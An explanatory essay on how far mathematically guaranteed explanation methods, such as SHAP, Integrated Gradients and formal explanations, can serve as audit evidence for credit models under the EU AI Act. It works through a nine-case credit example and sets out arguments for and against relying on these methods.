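# What regulators and auditors can conclude from explanation methods with mathematical guarantees

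## Explanation methods, their guarantees, and who relies on them

Explanation methods give people an understandable account of what a machine-learning model has done. Banks, insurers and employers use models too complex for anyone to read, so their software often produces an explanation alongside the decision, such as the reasons a loan was refused or a chart of the factors that raised a fraud score. The Bank for International Settlements paper *Managing explanations* (2025) calls explainability essential for accountability and regulatory compliance in finance, and adds that complex models are often hard to explain.

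Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are computed after the fact for a model that was not designed to be readable. A few come with mathematical proofs. One family of methods gives each input a number and guarantees that the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Formal explanations instead give a smallest set of input values that provably fixes the decision, whatever the other inputs are. A proof is attractive in an audit file because much of the other evidence there comes from the developer's own tests. How much a reader can conclude from a proof depends on what it covers and what the reader has to decide.

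### Who reads explanations

In the European Union, the main official readers of explanations are market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the AI Act. They decide whether a high-risk AI system, such as one that scores people for credit, conforms to the Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the financial supervisor normally does this for banks. Data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same legal conditions, do it for uses such as policing, border control and the courts. An authority can obtain documentation and data from the provider, which developed the system and placed it on the market. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge conformity and tests based on the documentation have proved insufficient. An explanation in the provider's file may therefore be among the first things it sees. According to the timeline in the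 European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027.

Auditors have narrower questions. An internal auditor or model-risk team decides whether the bank should keep using a model and under what limits, while an external auditor decides whether to vouch for the bank's account of it. They may receive material like that in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026), which matches charts of input contributions to the headings of US model-risk guidance for banks and offers the charts as an audit trail for individual transactions.

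People affected by a decision must choose whether to accept it, correct their data, apply again or contest it. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles some of them to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the party that uses the system in its own work (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants those explanations to let consumers challenge decisions about matters such as credit, insurance and jobs. The Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) tells businesses in a manual that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with its principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among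 Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the regulation and its purposes require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision. If the dispute reaches a court, the judge must settle whether the decision was lawful, or whether the explanation met the duty to explain.

A supervisor is therefore mostly concerned with thousands of future applicants, and an applicant with one decision already made, though both may receive the same chart.

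### A credit model with nine cases

A very small model makes it possible to check what an explanation conveys. Suppose a lender scores applicants on two inputs, a postcode band and the number of open credit lines, and adds a part for each:

score = A(postcode band) + B(open credit lines)

The lender approves every score of 0.45 or more. Each input takes three values, so nine scores make up the entire model.

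| | 0 open lines (B = 0.0) | 1 open line (B = 0.5) | 2 open lines (B = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band 0 (A = 0.4) | 0.4, refused | 0.9, approved | 0.5, approved |
| Band 1 (A = 0.2) | 0.2, refused | 0.7, approved | 0.3, refused |
| Band 2 (A = 0.0) | 0.0, refused | 0.5, approved | 0.1, refused |

The size of a feature's contribution to a score is defined only relative to a stated baseline. For example, an applicant in band 1 with one open credit line scores 0.7, of which 0.2 appears to come from the postcode term A and 0.5 from the credit line term B. But the lender could add 0.1 to every A and subtract 0.1 from every B without changing any score, and the same reading would then give 0.3 and 0.4.

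### Feature attribution and the baseline

Feature attribution methods give each input to a decision a number for its contribution to the output. They measure contributions against a reference case or population, called the baseline. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that a baseline is needed because people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For an image model, they use a black image to represent absence. For a table of applicants, the usual options are a row of zeros, an average applicant, or the whole population of past applicants.

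In the credit example, let the baseline be all nine cases with equal weight. A and B each average 0.2, so the baseline output is 0.4, and the attributions must account for the remaining 0.3 of the applicant's 0.7.

The choice of baseline can change the attribution even when the model and the prediction stay the same. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input receives one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second input receives everything, because only it has changed. Neither result is an error, because each compares the prediction with a different baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask researchers to report their assumptions together with the numbers.

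### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which has become a standard attribution method for credit and fraud models. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the players who jointly earned it, and treats the inputs as the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ inputs and $S$ any group of them. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the inputs in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the others take values from the baseline. The SHAP value of input $i$ is

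$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the average output when input $i$ joins the group $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the inputs arrive in random order. SHAP therefore averages, over all possible orders, the change each input causes when the applicant's values are revealed one at a time.

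Two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. Before either value is known, the average score is 0.4. Revealing postcode band 1 first leaves the average at 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and revealing the single credit line then raises it to 0.7. Revealing the credit line first raises the average to 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and revealing the postcode then changes nothing. Averaging the changes over both orders gives SHAP values of 0 for the postcode and +0.3 for the credit line.

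Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution has three properties at once. The attributions and the baseline output must sum to the prediction; a missing input must receive zero; and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. The proof assumes a definition of "missing", and two are in use. Lundberg and Lee use a conditional definition, which averages over cases that resemble the applicant on the inputs already revealed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, report that the most common implementation uses the marginal definition, the one in $v(S)$ above, which fills in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones. The two always agree when the inputs are statistically independent, as they are in the nine equally weighted cases, but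 they can differ for real applicants. The marginal version may average over combinations of inputs that few real people have. The conditional version can give a large attribution to an input the model never uses, because that input carries information about another one.

The exact formula requires $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. TreeSHAP is a faster way to compute exact values for models built from decision trees, but for most other models the software estimates them. These estimates can depend on the algorithm. In the fraud-detection study that matched SHAP charts to bank guidance, two SHAP algorithms ranked the inputs of the same neural network with a correlation of only 0.49, on a subset of 200 observations. An auditor who reads "SHAP values" in a file therefore cannot tell from that label alone which algorithm produced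 them or whether they are exact.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients for neural networks. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the case $x$ and adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the model, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. The derivative measures how fast the output changes as input $i$ changes, the integral averages that rate over the path, and the factor in front is the distance input $i$ travels. If the baseline is a population, the value is the mean of the values computed from each member. The calculation takes only 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, but the model must have useful gradients. A decision tree doesn't have them, and the credit table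 doesn't either unless someone fills in scores between the bands.

### Completeness and linearity

SHAP and Integrated Gradients share a guarantee called completeness. The attributions sum to the model's output minus its baseline output:

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where $X$ is drawn from the baseline. In the credit example 0 + 0.3 = 0.7 − 0.4, so completeness holds exactly. Writers on Shapley values call the same property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. The variety of names causes mistakes: *SHARC* (2026), which applies SHAP to bank capital requirements, lists local accuracy and efficiency as two separate requirements that the method meets.

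Sundararajan and colleagues described completeness only as a "sanity check" that the attributions are fairly comprehensive. They thought it most useful where the size of the score matters, as when an insurer sets a premium from credit data. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the original proof fails for some functions with kinks, and they give stricter smoothness conditions under which Integrated Gradients is complete.

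Two methods can divide the same correct total differently. Consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values assign one half to each input. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour their own method, Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". An exact total also does not show that the software estimated the parts well. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator of Shapley values, constrains its values to sum to the total, so they add up even when sampling error has distorted each of them.

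The second property the two methods share is linearity, which means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Bilodeau and colleagues use a version for models whose inputs do not interact, in which each input receives the attribution it would get if its own part were the entire model. Together with completeness, this determines the attributions in the credit example for every method that has both properties. The postcode part alone gives the applicant 0.2, which equals its average, so the postcode must receive 0. The credit part gives 0.5 against an average of 0.2, so the credit line must receive +0.3.

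### Faithfulness and fidelity

Completeness and linearity are properties that can be proved for a method, whereas faithfulness is a requirement people place on an explanation, that it reflect how the model produces its output. Shanklin and colleagues describe several tests of faithfulness that can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they note that some researchers use "completeness" and "fidelity" as synonyms for it. Using "completeness" this way is risky in an audit because a proof that a method is complete establishes only what its attributions add up to, which doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

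Fidelity here means only the share of cases in which a complex model and the simpler stand-in model used to explain it give the same output. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, a newsletter article on AI assurance from The Burden of Proof, warns that practitioners rarely measure the region where the two models disagree, and that a standard chart of input importance does not show it.

The credit table shows why that region is worth examining. The rule "approve applicants with exactly one open line" matches the lender's decision in eight of the nine cases, a fidelity of 89 per cent, and does not use postcodes. It fails for applicants in band 0 with two open lines, and the column for two open lines is the only one in which the postcode changes anyone's outcome.

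### Four kinds of claim

Someone who reads that the postcode contributed 0 and the credit line +0.3 could draw at least four kinds of conclusion.

A claim about the explanation's arithmetic says only that the attributions add up to the full difference between the two outputs, 0.7 and 0.4. Completeness proves this for the chosen baseline, and anyone who knows both outputs can check it by addition.

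"The lender approved this application because of the open credit line" is a claim about one approval, whereas the attributions divide up a score without using the threshold of 0.45. Testing the claim requires finding out what the lender would have decided if the applicant's details had been different.

A supervisor is more likely to want to know about the model's general behaviour, for instance whether it uses postcodes. The model in the table does use them, despite the zero, since an applicant with two open lines gets credit in band 0 and is refused in band 1. The zero means only that band 1 happens to be at the baseline average. Anyone can check this in a table of nine cases, but nobody can look it up in the same way for a neural network. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for sufficiently rich classes of model, complete and linear attributions can do no better than random guessing on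 questions of this type.

Finally, a court hearing a discrimination case may care whether the lender chose postcodes intending to exclude some neighbourhoods. The formulas take in a model, a case and a baseline, none of which shows why the lender chose postcodes.

All four concern the lender or its model. Whether a single open credit line makes people more likely to repay is a question about borrowers. *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-risk system, keeps that question separate by treating SHAP output as evidence about the model, not as a causal claim about borrowers' behaviour. An experiment by two Bank of England analysts supports that caution. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) generated artificial data with 50 inputs whose true weights they knew, fitted four types of model, and compared the true ranking of the inputs with the rankings from SHAP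 and three other methods. Over 500 repetitions, the rankings matched almost perfectly when the inputs were independent. When the inputs had a median correlation of about 0.20, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. Because the true ranking came from the process that generated the data, some of this drop may be due to the fitted models, which can spread weight over correlated inputs, rather than to the explanations. The result is most directly evidence against reading a SHAP ranking as a list of what drives repayment.

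Papers on finance often move from one kind of claim about explanation methods to another without noting the change. *SHARC* says SHAP's axioms "correspond directly" to what regulatory audits require of model documentation, which turns a mathematical claim into one about audits. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) says TreeSHAP supplies the type of evidence an auditor needs about why a system flagged a transaction, which is a claim about an individual decision. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) goes further. It treats the reasons a language model gives for its own credit assessments as unverified and checks them against SHAP values, which makes those values the standard for what drives the model.

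## The view that guaranteed explanations are sound audit evidence

Some researchers and audit practitioners hold that a proof about an explanation method makes its explanations good evidence. Auditors rely heavily on material from the company they are examining, which has an interest in the result. Such material deserves more weight when the company had little discretion over it and when others can repeat the work. A proof can help with both. Sarpong and Commey point out that a property such as completeness is a theorem about the method, so nobody has to establish it again for each dataset. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) describes formal explanations that are provably correct and free of redundancy as crucial in legal decisions and loan approval.

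### Why Shapley's conditions leave one rule

A lender that could divide a result among its inputs by any rule it liked might look for one that gave the postcode a small share. The Shapley value removes that freedom. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one rule meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always make the same difference receive equal shares.
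- Null player: an input that never makes a difference receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the total is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

The credit example shows how the proof works. This time the quantity to divide is the decision, which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The lender approves four of the nine cases, so the baseline output is an average of 4/9. It approves one of the three cases in band 1, so revealing only the applicant's postcode changes the average by 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9. It approves every case with one credit line, so revealing only the credit line changes the average by 1 − 4/9 = +5/9. Revealing both also changes it by +5/9.

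The proof breaks these changes into parts, each of which appears only once a particular group of inputs is known. The part for the postcode alone is −1/9, and the part for the credit line alone is 5/9. The change with both known is 5/9, so the joint part is 1/9. By the null player condition, an input outside a group gets none of that group's part. Symmetry and efficiency split the joint part equally, giving 1/18 to each input, and additivity allows each input's parts to be summed. The postcode must therefore receive −1/9 + 1/18 = −1/18, and the credit line 5/9 + 1/18 = 11/18. For any number of inputs, there is exactly one such breakdown, so no other division meets all four conditions.

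Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of their theorem about SHAP because they thought their other properties implied it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their rule reveals the inputs in one fixed order and credits each with the change it causes. It has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties but differs from SHAP. Without a symmetry requirement, a lender could use this rule to report a postcode contribution of 0 by revealing the credit line first, or −1/9 by revealing the postcode first.

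### What the uniqueness proof leaves to choice

The proof applies only after someone has chosen which quantity to divide among the inputs. With the same model, applicant and baseline, the postcode's SHAP value is 0 for the applicant's score and −1/18 for the decision. Someone must also choose the baseline and how to fill in missing inputs, even when using TreeSHAP.

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of versions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten inputs, and it used only three. The conditional version of SHAP, computed from the training data, still gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused inputs. A version that took missing values from a single reference case gave them zero. They also proved that this single-reference version and Integrated Gradients are each the only method that satisfies its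 own list of conditions. The two lists differ slightly, so uniqueness is not a reason to choose one method over the other.

The freedom to choose a baseline has legitimate uses. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused loan applicant may be better served by a baseline that shares the applicant's age, so that the attributions cover only things the applicant can change. But a lender could also choose a baseline that shares the applicant's postcode band, and the postcode would then receive an attribution of zero, however the model used it.

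Defenders of the view can reply that a supervisor or an audit standard should fix these choices in advance. If the output, the baseline and the treatment of missing inputs are fixed, two people who compute exact SHAP values from the same model must get the same numbers. The uniqueness proof then does limit the provider's discretion, but the limit comes from the fixed specification as much as from the theorem. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item reporting checklist for research papers, and an auditor could ask a provider for similar disclosures.

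### Formal explanations, step by step

A formal explanation concerns the decision itself, and it needs no baseline. Let $C$ be the model's decision, $v$ the applicant's values and $E$ a set of inputs. The set is sufficient if

$$C(x)=C(v)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in E$$

A set of inputs that guarantees the decision is a formal explanation if it is also minimal, meaning that removing any input would break the guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to find one. The procedure starts with all the applicant's values fixed and frees one of them. A solver then checks whether the decision can change, by either finding a counterexample or proving that none exists. If the decision can change, the value goes back into the fixed set; otherwise it stays out. The procedure then moves to the next input.

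For the band 1 applicant with one open credit line, the steps are short:

1. Free the postcode. Applicants with one line score 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, all above the threshold of 0.45, so the decision cannot change and the postcode stays out.
2. Free the credit line as well. An applicant in band 1 with no open lines scores 0.2 and is refused, so the credit line goes back in.

The formal explanation is "one open credit line". It supports the sentence "the lender approved this application because of the open credit line" better than SHAP does, because having one open line guarantees approval in every postcode band. The explanation also truthfully omits the postcode, even though the postcode decides the outcome for applicants with two open lines.

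Running the procedure on all nine cases would reveal that the model uses postcodes. The postcode appears in the formal explanations of the three applicants with two lines and in no others. A single appearance proves that the model uses postcodes, because if it ignored them, the guarantee would hold without the postcode. Its absence from one explanation proves only that this applicant's decision does not need it.

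Formal explanations have two further limits as audit evidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), which studies gradient-boosted trees, a model type common in credit scoring, notes that these explanations guarantee the output class but not the score. The explanation "one open credit line" guarantees approval, but the score can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, which matters if the lender uses it to set the interest rate. A decision can also have several formal explanations. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or lives in postcode band 0. For an applicant with both, freeing the postcode first yields the explanation "guarantor", and freeing the guarantor first yields "band 0". Both are correct, so an auditor who wants to know whether the postcode alone was enough for approval needs all the minimal explanations or control over the order in which features are freed.

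In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) combine the two kinds of guarantee, partly because SHAP can give zero to an input that determines the decision on its own. They keep Shapley's rule but replace the average output with a test that returns 1 if a set of inputs is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the credit example, the credit line receives a score of 1 and the postcode 0. No fast exact algorithm for these scores exists yet, so their software estimates them by sampling.

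### How far the proofs scale

The time needed to compute a formal explanation depends heavily on the type of model. For several families, including decision trees and linear models, known algorithms have running times that grow only moderately with the size of the problem. Explanations are much harder to compute for random forests and neural networks. For a neural network, the standard procedure needs one solver check per input, and each check is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

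Bassan and colleagues reduced the computation required by merging neurons that behave alike. They built the smaller network so that any set sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, and enlarged it only when a check failed. They compared their method with the standard procedure and with Anchors, a popular method that uses sampling to look for a sufficient set but does not prove that the set is sufficient.

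| Image set | Standard procedure, per image | With merged neurons, per image | Anchors sets that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 208 seconds | 122 seconds | 25% |
| Small colour photographs | 1,838 seconds | 1,180 seconds | 3% |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds | 17% |

The last column is the best evidence in this work for requiring a proof. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but at least three quarters of the sets it produced did not guarantee the prediction.

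*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses faster, approximate checks that can free many inputs at once. An approximate check may keep an input it could have freed, but it never certifies a false guarantee. On one traffic-sign network, the method averaged 7.4 seconds, against 185 for the leading earlier tool, and produced slightly smaller explanations (322 inputs instead of 338). The paper also reports the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network on which exact methods are impractical.

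These results rest on a weaker guarantee than the one in the credit example, because in both studies the free inputs could move only within a small range around their original values. Boumazouza and colleagues used ranges of 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. For a loan, such an explanation would show only that small changes in, say, the applicant's income would not change the decision, not that the decision would be the same at any income. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

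Credit models often have far fewer inputs than an image has pixels, and some belong to the easier families. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues propose checking sufficiency only against a sample of inputs and outputs, which is fast and needs no access to the model's internals. However, the guarantee covers only that sample. If the sample in the credit example lacked the band 0 applicant with two open lines, the procedure would find that two open lines guarantee refusal, even though the missing applicant is the one exception.

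### When explanations save an auditor work

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines whether explanations help an auditor who cannot see inside a model. The auditor submits cases, and the company returns a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to find out whether the model is sensitive to a chosen input, meaning that at least one pair of cases differs only in that input and receives different decisions. In the credit table, two of the nine pairs that differ only in postcode receive different decisions.

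Without explanations, the auditor can test pairs at random. If one pair in a hundred reveals the sensitivity, about 300 pairs give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Yadav and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, a single query is enough if the company returns the closest counterfactual explanation. The shortest route from an input $x$ to the decision boundary runs along the vector of weights $w$, so for the counterfactual $x'$

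$$x-x'\;\propto\; w$$

If the chosen input is the same in $x$ and $x'$, its weight is zero and the model ignores it.

The result depends on knowing that the model is linear. The lender's score rises between zero and one open credit line and falls between one and two, so it is not linear in the number of lines. The closest counterfactual for the band 1 applicant changes only the credit line, so an auditor using the one-query test would wrongly conclude that the model ignores postcodes.

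Other explanations help less in the worst case. An auditor may learn no more from the regions of equal decisions that Anchors returns than from the decisions alone. For a decision tree, where the explanation is the path the case took through the tree, the number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of nodes. Typical cases took far fewer queries. On a credit-default dataset, auditing a tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries on average with explanations and 905 with random testing. On an income dataset, auditing a tree with 188 nodes took 11 queries with explanations and 248 with random testing.

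XAudit therefore supports the view by showing a measurable benefit for counterfactuals and decision paths, but not for SHAP or Integrated Gradients. The proofs assume that the company answers truthfully, and Yadav and colleagues concede that an auditor could not detect answers taken entirely from a different model.

### Internal audits and compliance scores

Practitioners mostly apply the view to SHAP. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, written for internal auditors by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues at the consultancy Protiviti, treats the lack of any means of explaining a system's outputs as a design deficiency. If the system is already in use, the paper suggests that auditors add an explanation tool themselves, probably with outside experts, and use it to test how the system works in practice. This is stronger than accepting a chart from the provider, because the auditor makes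 the choices that the uniqueness proof leaves open.

Damen and colleagues describe SHAP as "mathematically grounded" in their comparison of methods, though they rate its clarity as low. They demonstrate it on a random forest that predicts loan defaults. The forest classified 148 of 200 test loans correctly, whereas a rule that called every loan good would have classified 165 correctly. SHAP values for the forest would add up just as exactly as those for a better model. Damen and colleagues ask for performance information alongside explanations, and they warn that explanation methods do not guarantee that decisions are legitimate, reliable or unbiased.

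Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to quantify such judgements. They took ten methods that recur in surveys of the field and scored each from 1 to 5 on properties grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. A legal expert among them worked out which properties each provision of the AI Act requires. Mandatory properties received a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. A method's compliance score for a provision is its average over the groups of properties the provision requires, so the scores for Articles 13 and 14 leave out complexity. The researchers excluded methods of the wrong scope, such as those that explain only single decisions when the provision calls for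 documentation of the whole model.

SHAP had the highest overall score for every provision. It scored 0.80 for the right to an explanation in Article 86, ahead of Anchors at 0.68. For instructions and human oversight under Articles 13 and 14, it scored 0.84, against 0.70 for RuleSHAP, a method that uses SHAP values to build readable rules. For technical documentation under Article 11 and Annex IV, it led RuleSHAP by only 0.76 to 0.73.

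SHAP's Article 86 score of 0.80 is the average of its scores for faithfulness (1.00), robustness (0.80) and complexity (0.60). Its faithfulness score is 1.00 because it received 5 for including only inputs that matter and 5 for leaving none of them out. Sovrano and colleagues also gave SHAP a 3 for completeness, by which they mean covering the model's full rationale, but they judged that Article 86 does not require it.

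Sovrano and colleagues state that the scores are not proof of legal compliance and have meaning only relative to the ten methods compared, none of which produces formal explanations. The two property scores of 5 apply to exact SHAP values and may be too high for estimates. The rankings held when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the property scores. If both 5s fell to 3, SHAP's score for Article 86 would drop to 0.67, just behind Anchors.

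## The view that auditors should test the system or require a simpler one

Critics of post-hoc explanations think auditors should test a system's decisions directly or press the provider to use a model that people can read. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue for testing in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They say that people usually demand explanations from someone whose interests oppose theirs, and that post-hoc methods let that party choose among many defensible explanations. An examiner with enough access to check an explanation could, they argue, test the decisions instead. They wrote while the AI Act was still a draft, and they mainly criticized SHAP, counterfactual explanations and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's outputs around a single case.

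### Opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Developers debugging a model, or a company building a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it, gain nothing from a misleading explanation. But a bank that refuses a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to pick one that is hard to contest. Repeated dealings can keep an explainer honest, because a false explanation damages trust later, but a loan applicant may ask only once.

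This describes applicants and supervisors better than it does some other readers. A bank's model-risk team wants to find faults before a supervisor does, so its position is largely cooperative. Bordt and colleagues treat the developer and the user of a system as one party, on the grounds that their interests typically align. But the AI Act separates provider from deployer, and a bank that has bought a faulty credit model has good reason to want the fault exposed.

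### The provider's choices

The provider controls the explanation method, its settings, the model and the baseline data. Bordt and colleagues showed on public datasets how much each choice matters. For the same model and the same person in a census dataset, SHAP attributed a large share of the predicted income to age, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to capital gains. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

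Defenders of SHAP can propose a specification that fixes the method, the settings and the baseline, but it would leave the choice of model open. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. Both explanations could still be right, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways.

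A more serious problem is that a provider can change the explanations of real cases by changing the model's outputs for cases that never occur. Suppose nobody in postcode band 2 ever has exactly one open credit line, and let the baseline be the other eight cases with equal weight. For the band 1 applicant with one line, the usual version of SHAP combines that single line with every postcode band in the baseline, including band 2, so it uses the model's score for the case that never occurs. If the lender lowers that score from 0.5 to 0.3, the postcode's SHAP value for this applicant changes from −0.025 to exactly 0, while every real applicant keeps the same score.

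Formal explanations leave the provider fewer choices. They need no baseline, and for a given model the main choice is the order in which the procedure frees the inputs. Bordt and colleagues object that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. This objection also applies to formal explanations, because a decision can have several, but each is a proved fact about the model.

### Testing the decisions directly

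Even to check that an explanation has anything to do with the decisions, an examiner needs query access, which means being able to submit cases and see the outputs. Bordt and colleagues conclude that once an examiner has it, "the explanations are useless". An auditor of the credit model who wants to know whether postcodes affect decisions can hold the number of credit lines at two and vary the postcode:

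| Applicant with two open lines | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Band 0 | 0.5 | approved |
| Band 1 | 0.3 | refused |
| Band 2 | 0.1 | refused |

The decision differs between band 0 and the other two bands, so three queries prove that the postcode can decide an application. The SHAP value of 0 for the band 1 applicant with one open line did not reveal this. But the auditor has to test the right applicants, because the lender refuses applicants from all three bands if they have no open lines and approves them all if they have one.

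Bordt and colleagues also suggest measuring fairness on data the examiner has chosen. One measure, demographic parity, compares approval rates between groups. With the nine cases weighted equally, the lender approves two thirds of band 0 and one third of each of the other bands. Another measure, equal opportunity, compares groups' approval rates only among people who would have repaid. It requires repayment records, which the examiner can't get by querying the model.

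### What tests leave open

Few real models have only nine cases. Twenty inputs with three values each produce about 3.5 billion combinations, which would take about 40 days to test at 1,000 queries a second, and Bordt and colleagues say that systems often describe people by dozens or hundreds of inputs. The auditor therefore has to test a sample. A single flipped decision proves that an input matters, but finding none in a sample doesn't prove that it never does. If changing the postcode flips the decision in one pair of cases out of 10,000, a test of 300 random pairs will miss it about 97 per cent of the time. A solver like those used for formal explanations could check the remaining cases, but it generally needs access to the model's internals.

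Changing one input at a time can also fail to detect a substitute for that input. If the lender replaces the postcode with the branch where the applicant banks, varying the postcode will have no effect, though the same neighbourhoods may still lose out. The auditor must compare outcomes for real groups of people to detect this.

Bordt and colleagues concede that researchers still need to work out what auditors can establish through query access. Access to the source code and training data allows stronger tests, including retraining the model, but these require staff and money. EU supervisors will often have to start with query access because the AI Act limits their access to source code.

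### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the problem by using models that need no separate explanation. Their designers restrict them to a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of separate parts. The credit table is one such model, and anyone who has it can see where the postcode matters.

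Rudin argues that a simpler stand-in cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. A stand-in that agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about it in the other 10 per cent, and the reader may not know which those are. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, also warns in its guidance, *Annexe 3*, that stand-ins often fail to capture interactions between inputs. A stand-in can also match the outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that used race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

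Babic and Cohen (2023), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, call post-hoc explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" and often of very little value to legislators. Rudin goes further and writes that explanations "must be wrong", which is too strong for formal explanations. For example, "one open credit line guarantees approval" is true, although it describes only part of the lender's model.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs, which would include most credit records. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct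 and incorrect predictions. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

$$\text{error rate}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. CORELS can prove that no other list in its search does better on the training data, so its mathematical guarantee applies to the choice of model. Short models are also easier to use correctly because staff have fewer entries to fill in. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

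COMPAS is weak evidence about complexity, though. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison mainly shows that a secret model was no more accurate than a public one.

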